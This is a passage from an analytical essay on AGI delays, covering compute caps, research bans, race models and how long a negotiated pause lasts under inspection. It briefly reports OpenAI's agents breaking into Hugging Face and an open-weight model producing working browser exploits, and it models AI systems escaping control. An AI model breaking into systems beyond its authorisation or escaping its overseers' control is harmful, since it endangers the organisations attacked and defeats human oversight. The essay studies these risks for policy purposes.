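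A lag of months is much shorter than the wait before a small group could afford to train the same model. If training costs fall threefold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion takes more than four years to fall below $10 million. Most people will therefore get a capability when some well-funded developer releases the weights. Developers change their minds about releasing them. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1. A government worried about proliferation could restrict releases of the most dangerous models without delaying AI.

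### When AI is late because it is hard to build

During a technical delay, nobody can copy, buy or steal AGI because it does not exist yet. But chips, trained engineers and published methods can still spread, and they determine how many groups can build AGI once it becomes possible.

Many groups might be able to build AGI if its arrival depends on a new insight. Suppose someone finds that insight in 2036, and the training run it requires would cost $100 million at today's chip prices. If chips keep getting cheaper at their recent rate, the run will cost under $2 million by then. Many universities and medium-sized companies could pay that, as could some criminal organisations, if they knew the method.

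The discoverer might keep the method secret, but the news that it works would help others. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had shown it was possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, despite limited public information.

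If compute is the obstacle to AGI, hardly anyone but the largest developer will be able to afford the training run that first produces it, so a later date does not by itself add many builders on the day AGI arrives. The cost then starts to fall, and others would be able to afford a $1 billion system much sooner than a $100 billion one.

### When people hold AI back

A deliberate delay may begin when developers know that the next capability is within reach or have already built it, as OpenAI had when it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone who stole a withheld model's weights could use it without training it, given enough chips to run it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. If a halt comes before anyone trains the dangerous model, there are no weights to steal, and smaller projects have to train their own.

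Governments could try to stop those projects with a cap on training compute, but a fixed cap gets weaker every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

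Suppose algorithms kept improving threefold a year under this cap. A legal run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After five years, it would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about half the compute of Grok 4. To hold capability at its original level, governments would have to keep lowering the limit:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Limit after five years (FLOP) | Time until the limit reaches 10^22 |
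|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 10^22 | 10^19 | 2 years |

If the limit fell to 10^22 FLOP, it would forbid runs as small as those that originally needed no permission. One H100 chip working at a third of its peak speed could finish such a run in about a year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think monitoring them would be wrong.

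A cap on the number of operations in a run is just as strict when chips get cheaper, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is the same size whatever it costs. But cheaper chips let more people afford a run of that size, so inspectors have more places to watch.

### What a freeze on algorithm research would change

Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research into better general-purpose AI algorithms. If nobody found any improvements, the cap would not need to fall. A capability that initially cost $1 billion would get cheaper only as chips did, and would still cost about $140 million after five years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, it would cost about $560,000 by then.

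An algorithm is harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues argue that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for algorithmic research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A new method in such a run would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

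Some gains would probably continue despite a ban. Developers could clean their data better or distil models that are already public, and if Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, those gains could be considerable. One secret discovery could also undo much of the ban's effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Methods outside deep learning, the approach behind present models, might need far less compute, and a cap on compute would then do little to stop them.

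Like a limit on chips, a cap on training runs could slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past work which found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A shortage of compute gives developers a reason to look for efficient designs, as DeepSeek did, but Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute have made many of the most notable discoveries. An estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year may therefore be too high under a strict cap. Nobody has observed progress under such a cap, though, and a treaty that relied on slower progress would need a way to lower its limits if progress turned out to be faster than expected.

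Neither a cap nor a research ban binds a state that stays outside the agreement.

### The case for letting weaker AI spread

Many people think the wide spread of AI short of AGI is good, and Forethought weakly agrees. People who can run a model on their own machines can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work, and safety researchers can study its weights. Network defenders can use it too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos says this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

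In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical software, but they expect a dangerous period before then. They also think some new technology will almost certainly be too hard to defend against.

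Wide diffusion probably helps more in a technical delay than in an imposed one, especially when compute is the obstacle. Nobody restricts the weaker models, and they keep improving, so governments and businesses get better tools each year and can learn from a series of smaller problems before AGI arrives. If AI plateaus instead, people still have years to learn to use it, but with tools that hardly change.

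With a deliberate delay, the benefit depends on whether people can keep using present models. Scher and colleagues would let them, and would also allow new AI for particular tasks, such as driving. Even a ban on present models could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

A deliberate delay may help defenders in one way that continued progress towards a distant AGI would not. If the most capable models stopped improving, software companies could work through the existing flaws in their products without new kinds of attack appearing every few months. A technical plateau would also allow this.

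Extra time helps much less when attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. If existing models make such weapons easier to build, each year of either kind of delay gives more people access to those models, whether or not it produces a defence.

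## Does a later arrival make developers race harder?

If a delay lets more groups build advanced AI, it also lets more groups compete to build it first. Competition becomes dangerous when developers neglect safety to win. How much they neglect it depends on how much more the winner gains than the losers, how many competitors there are, how far apart their capabilities are, and how close they think they are to building advanced AI.

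*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the usual argument for racing. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with more weight on the rival's if the two are hostile. A country that pauses to work on safety while its rival continues becomes less secure at once, whereas the danger from a misaligned system lies in the future. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries cut safety work to the minimum, although both would be better off if both took care.

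### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

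A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A small µ means that teams differ little in skill, so cutting safety can easily decide the race.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating another team is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when

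s = µ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety level.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. If every team knows every other's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

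| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

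Armstrong et al. found that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but they assumed that the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer unless the race is very decisive, because countries that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

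### A distant or uncertain finish

A delay caused by technical difficulty can add competitors and shrink the leader's advantage, especially if AI depends on an insight no one has had yet. In the model with public knowledge, halving the leader's advantage halves its safety level.

Evidence is mixed on whether a smaller gap between contenders makes them more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, so a delay that lets laggards catch up might reduce their motive to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models countries deciding when to use a risky technology, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Catching up could then make it less careful. A game with paid participants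 is weak evidence about governments, but both results suggest that the effect of a smaller gap depends on who is behind and how hostile the rivals are.

Developers have less reason to cut corners when AGI is further away. A company that saves three months by testing less gains a great deal if AGI is a year away, but if it is fifteen years away, rivals have plenty of time to catch up. In that case the less-tested model also won't be the AGI itself, so the shortcut does less harm, provided the company returns to careful testing in time. Companies still compete for customers, though, and they may neglect safety to do so even if they think AGI is decades away.

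The two main causes of a technical delay, a missing insight and a lack of compute, have opposite effects on racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers must search through a wide range of ideas, and high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one. If AGI needs an unknown insight, decisiveness should be low. Many groups may be searching, but a laggard can get lucky, and cutting safety does little to improve anyone's odds. If AGI only needs more compute, few groups can compete, but the route is clear and the fastest group will probably win.

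Uncertainty about a rival's progress can make a race worse even when developers are also uncertain about the technology. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The government favoured speed, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

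Once someone announces the missing insight, though, many groups may suddenly be a year from the finish. The race that follows could be worse than one today, because it would have more contenders, smaller leads and a clear route. The quiet years beforehand would help only if governments used them to prepare.

### When would a country choose to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, each of two countries either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control. A country that pauses takes full precautions and moves more slowly, so if both pause, one still wins, but safely.

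A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. A loss of control costs both countries C, which can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than losing to a rival. Two more variables determine who wins: the gap in capability between the countries, Δ, and technological uncertainty, σ. If both make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

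1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A country that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. This multiplier is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and 2.1 when σ is 0.2. If two equal countries agree to pause and one breaks the agreement, its chance of winning therefore rises from 50 per cent to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

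Neither country gains by breaking a joint pause if, for each of them,

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

where p is the other country's chance of winning if both pause. A similar formula gives the much higher cost at which a country would pause even if its rival raced. For two equal countries, the formulas give:

| Winner's advantage (W) and uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause holds if C is at least | A country pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
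|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C is below the value in the middle column, both countries race. If it is between the values in the middle and right-hand columns, each country will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If it is above the value in the right-hand column, both pause regardless. When one country is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. For example, with Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which is enough to make it race.

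Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They conclude that certainty about feasibility encourages racing, and that moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. Their formula supports a slightly different conclusion. It assumes that one of the countries always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins, and a high σ resembles low decisiveness in the earlier model.

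Doubt about feasibility by itself would not change the result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is impossible, in which case each country gets the same payoff whether it raced or paused. This halves the difference in expected payoff between racing and pausing, but the better choice stays the same. Doubt does discourage racing if a country loses the money it spent on racing when superintelligence proves impossible. That is realistic, since data centres are expensive, but the model includes no such cost.

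The result also depends on the assumed 15 per cent risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues chose in light of surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the risk were only 5 per cent, governments of equal countries would have to consider a loss of control nearly twice as bad for a joint pause to hold, with the threshold rising from 1.6 to 2.9 at σ = 0.1 and W = 1.

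The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, lists several other simplifications. In the model, each country chooses once, knows how far ahead or behind it is, and acts as a single decision-maker, without elections or disagreements between ministries. The race also ends when one country wins, though in reality the loser might still build its own superintelligence. The model shows that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, but it can't establish whether one is in any country's interest now.

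Its results apply differently to the two kinds of delay. During a technical delay caused by a missing insight, uncertainty about which group will succeed is high, so racing gains little. A government that imposes a delay is usually convinced that superintelligence is feasible and knows roughly how developers would build it, so it is more likely to face the conditions in the first row of the table.

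### Pausing alone and pausing together

Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* extends his takeoff model to three competing companies. Each gains from arriving early, bears only part of the danger it creates, and competes for a commercial prize. When they race, takeoff again lasts 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule sets every company's research share to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 per cent.

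Competition for the prize accounts for most of the hurry. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while without the prize a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. Gan did not measure how strongly companies respond to the prize. He assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and calculated the response that would produce that share.

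If a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. In the same model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would have little effect. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

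When one company pauses alone, how much it loses depends on how long its rivals need to catch up. The pause does not necessarily make them race harder. In Gan's model, rivals ease off a little when one company does, while in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard sees a chance to overtake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a leader that is too far ahead of what safety research can handle may choose to stop and wait while the company behind it races to catch up, because a disaster would end the leader's profits too.

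A joint pause stops the visible race, but developers can still compete to be ready for the restart. The developer with the most chips would probably lead once a cap on training runs ended, so competition might shift from training models to building data centres. A shorter pause leaves less time for this, but it also brings the restart closer.

Secret work is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable systems for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. In a pause that depends on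 each side responding to the other's cheating, openness helps both sides keep to it. Inspectors could provide some of that openness.

Companies and governments usually consider a deliberate delay when AI has just done something alarming, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same event often shows that AI is powerful and that the race is nearly over. At that point a few months' advantage may decide who wins, and the leaders have the most to lose by stopping. An agreement made ten years earlier would meet less resistance from people who hoped to win, but they would also see less reason to sign it.

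Fear of disaster also rises as AI gets closer, and that fear favours a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that think the risk is low always race, while a high enough risk makes racing irrational. Between those extremes, either racing or joint restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. The outcome of a late pause therefore depends on whether an alarming event raises people's fear of catastrophe more than their hope of winning. Both models allow either result, and neither shows which is more common.

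### The case against racing to AGI

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that a country should race out of self-interest. That view rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate every other country), national security depends on who gets that advantage, and rivals are racing or probably will. They mostly accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that racing is still a bad choice.

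Their main objection is that racing raises many risks at once. Misaligned AI could take over, the people who control an aligned AGI could misuse it, and a country that fears losing might start a war to prevent its rival from winning. Solving alignment would prevent only the first. Faster AI progress also can't replace the time institutions need, because legislatures and treaty negotiators work slowly and racing countries keep secrets from the public.

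Racing also weakens safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of that research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the others. A leader might need to be many generations ahead, while its rivals can steal its models, train on their outputs or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might create a large lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, and if they did, no country would have the advantage.

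Four payoff tables for two countries illustrate the argument, changing one figure at a time. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoff to a country | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

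The last column describes a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the assumptions that motivate the United States to race also imply a trust dilemma.

The best reply is that a country whose rival races anyway already faces most of the dangers, so joining the race adds little risk and reduces the chance of being dominated. The payoffs support this reply, since in every column racing against a racer is better than being the only one to hold back. Before the last change, racing is at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, so the case against racing depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation. With the final payoffs taken literally, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race.

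Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival is not certain to race, and is less likely to if other countries hold back. They wrote in 2025 that countries were not yet in a race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. A country that started racing because it feared a race could therefore cause one. They add that verified agreements, and perhaps threats of sabotage, could also discourage a rival from racing, but they worry that such threats could lead to war.

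Some doubt that such agreements are possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead of China, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, is more neutral. In its model, two countries are likely to speed up whenever the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the gain and the risk, and governments act on their own estimates of both.

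Several arguments against racing depend on what causes a delay. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon. A technical delay makes that assumption false, while a deliberate delay leaves it intact. The argument about slow institutions applies to both kinds of delay, since laws and treaties take years to put in place. The argument about stopping when a test fails applies mainly to deliberate delay, because a technical delay gives researchers time but doesn't give any company or government the power to stop later, when the dangerous models arrive.

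The doubt about dominance is stronger after a lone pause, because the pause lets rivals close the gap. It is weaker if a secret insight ends a technical delay, because the discoverer could use years of accumulated chips before anyone else understood the method. The claim that restraint encourages restraint applies only to deliberate delay, because a country reveals something about its intentions by choosing to stop but not by failing to build AGI.

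## How long can a deliberate delay last, alone or by agreement?

A technical delay needs no enforcement. If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made, companies can't end the delay just by deciding to, and governments don't have to trust each other to respect it. A deliberate delay lasts only while the people who imposed it are willing and able to continue, and whoever breaks it first may gain a lead.

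A forecast that AGI is ten years away already allows for everybody's efforts to build it sooner, whereas a ten-year treaty may collapse early. If such a treaty had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would last 6.2 years on average and have a 35 per cent chance of reaching its end date. Assuming that both delays provide ten years for alignment research ignores this risk.

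### Stopping alone

If one country stops and its rivals don't, it can wait only until the closest rival catches up. Scher and colleagues think a lone American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company did so, which is roughly the size of the lead itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason to expect longer. In his model the follower's progress has two sources:

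speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the fraction of it that the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to learn each month, until it has only its own research to rely on. Suppose that own research proceeds at a constant speed, and let u be the ratio of borrowed to own progress when the leader halts. Then

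catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the second ratio is 2, so u must be about 3.9. The follower would close 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and take another six to close the rest. About 80 per cent of its early progress would come from the leader. In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the share is 81 per cent.

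Gan calculated the 81 per cent from two judgments by AI Futures Project, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. It is the share the follower would have to borrow for both to be true. With a four-month lead and the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent, and with an eight-month lead it would be 58 per cent. The calculation shows that a one-year catch-up time is possible with a six-month lead, but it is not independent evidence that China would need a year.

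Estimates of America's lead vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China only three to six months behind, although America has about five times the compute. It attributes the small gap to each country dividing its chips among many companies. Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China could therefore catch up faster by concentrating its chips in one project, and an American pause would give it a good reason to try. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that China's best models lag by several months or more. He also said that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and are not aiming at AGI. If he is right, China may be in less of a hurry than race models assume.

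| Estimate of the American lead | Lead in months | Catch-up time if it is twice the lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins* | 3–6 | 6–12 |
| AI Futures Project, figures that Gan uses | 4–8 | 8–16 |
| Amodei, usual upper limit | 6–12 | 12–24 |

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development to gain an extra year or two. A pause by the United States alone would gain one year if its lead were at least six months. Gaining two years would require a twelve-month lead, which Amodei calls rare, and Gan's doubling would also have to hold.

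### Slowing down alone

A slowdown can last longer than a full stop. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. At equal capability, that research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. Because speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader can match it with less than 1 per cent of its compute. If the leader uses 0.85 per cent of its compute for capability research, its takeoff lasts 47 months instead of 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. If it uses 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

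In theory, then, a country could get Amodei's year or two by itself, but its rival might not slow down. Gan assumes that the follower races and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, so a leader that goes very slowly leaves the follower working for years with increasingly dangerous systems. The table gives the probability of catastrophe anywhere in the world during takeoff. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's, while the last column assumes that both takeoffs run to completion.

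| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Compute floors: 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Only older models in AI research | 87% | 97% |
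| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling on risk, AI Futures Project's preferred rule, reduces the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent. But it is the worst of the pacing rules when a rival is racing, because it slows the leader late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up at high capability. A country choosing among the rules would therefore need to know whether it expected to be racing anyone. Gan treats the follower's behaviour as fixed, so the table leaves out the possibility that American restraint would make China more cautious.

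The two columns also differ on a lone pause, which lowers the probability from 80 to 29 per cent if the winner can make everyone safe, but only from 99 to 94 per cent if it can't. In the second case, with compute floors of 7.7 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, the probability is 90 per cent when the follower learns only from its own work, and 35 per cent when it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A country that slows down alone would therefore do well to publish its safety research, even if it hides everything else.

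Governments can also gain time by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge leaks to the follower, which resembles better security at AI companies, lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which resembles export controls, lengthens it to 13.3 months. The United States is pursuing export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

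A single company can pause for much less time before its rivals catch up, because its rivals at home have similar amounts of compute. One of Gan's formulas covers a follower that has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from it. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months rather than six, because more chips are available now than when the leader did the same work. For a three-month lead, which is plausible between American laboratories, the formula gives about 2.6 months. The company pauses of 2026 were short enough to fit within that time, but a year-long pause would be too long.

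### The clock on a joint pause

If both countries stop, neither loses ground to the other by waiting. In Gan's scenario, if the danger ends with the first arrival, a joint pause with safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months, 7 per cent if it lasts 24 and 2.3 per cent if it lasts 36. If both takeoffs must run to completion, the 24-month pause leaves the probability at 79 per cent.

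Either country might secretly resume, and its rival must then notice and restart before the cheater catches up or gets decisively ahead. Compute keeps growing during the pause, and on Gan's assumptions research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has four times the research capacity it had at the beginning, while the leader hasn't advanced. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 rather than to 3, because the part of the follower's progress that it borrows from the leader doesn't grow with its chips.

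Whether both sides keep to the agreement depends on four outcomes, to which Gan gives illustrative values for each country. A joint pause is worth 2.5, cheating without an answer from the rival 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival races 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. If they find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheater is left with the race. Cheating stops paying when

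m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / response time = 0.383 / response time

Response time is the catch-up time minus the time the other country needs to restart. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The two limits are equal when the response time is 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time reaches that level 18.9 months into the pause.

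| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would accept the price. The visible gap in capability stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would see no warning.

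The date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
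| The countries are equal, and a lead of 12 months' progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has the leader's compute | The pause never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making the joint pause safer. Gan estimates that it cuts the remaining risk by about a third, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and lets both countries accept a shorter response time. In the half-cost case, the pause holds until its scheduled end at month 36 is too close for cheating to succeed first. Between near equals, whether a pause can begin at all depends on cheap monitoring. Halving its cost makes it possible to deter a follower with as much compute as the leader, at least at the start.

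### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he presents the dates as boundaries that depend on his inputs. When he replaces the example's mild risks with those of his own takeoff scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the benefit of cooperation is so small that it lasts only until month 0.1.

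Deterrence in this game is also weak. At the start of the pause, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme in time, just enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government worried about its survival might insist that no more than one attempt in ten could succeed. That would require a detection rate of about 0.19 per month, which takes 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would buy at Gan's price, so the pause would never start.

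The clock also depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss because, for example, the cheater could use a temporary advantage in a war. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. If only reaching expert-level AI first mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage and the clock would matter much less.

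The most important assumption for policy is that compute keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, but the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every nine, based on the Epoch AI figure quoted earlier of 2.6-fold growth a year. At that rate the clock would run roughly a third more slowly. If an agreement also froze the number of chips, catch-up time would stay at twelve months and the clock would stop, unless algorithms improved in secret. The limit on chips that would prevent a rebound at the end of a pause would therefore also help the pause last.

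### Plan A and the MIRI agreement

AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 in the essay *AI 2040*. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power over AI across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare.

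Five years is much longer than any date in Gan's tables, but continuing his equations to month 60 gives a catch-up time of about 1.1 months. That is hardly enough to confirm a suspicion of cheating, and too short to restart a research programme. The figure applies to a pause at the level of fully automated coding, whereas Plan A would pause later, so it shows only how quickly the time to respond can shrink. Gan also assumes that the cheater can use all its research capacity. If inspectors know where nearly every chip is, a secret project has only the hidden ones, and a government that wanted to use the rest would have to seize audited data centres openly.

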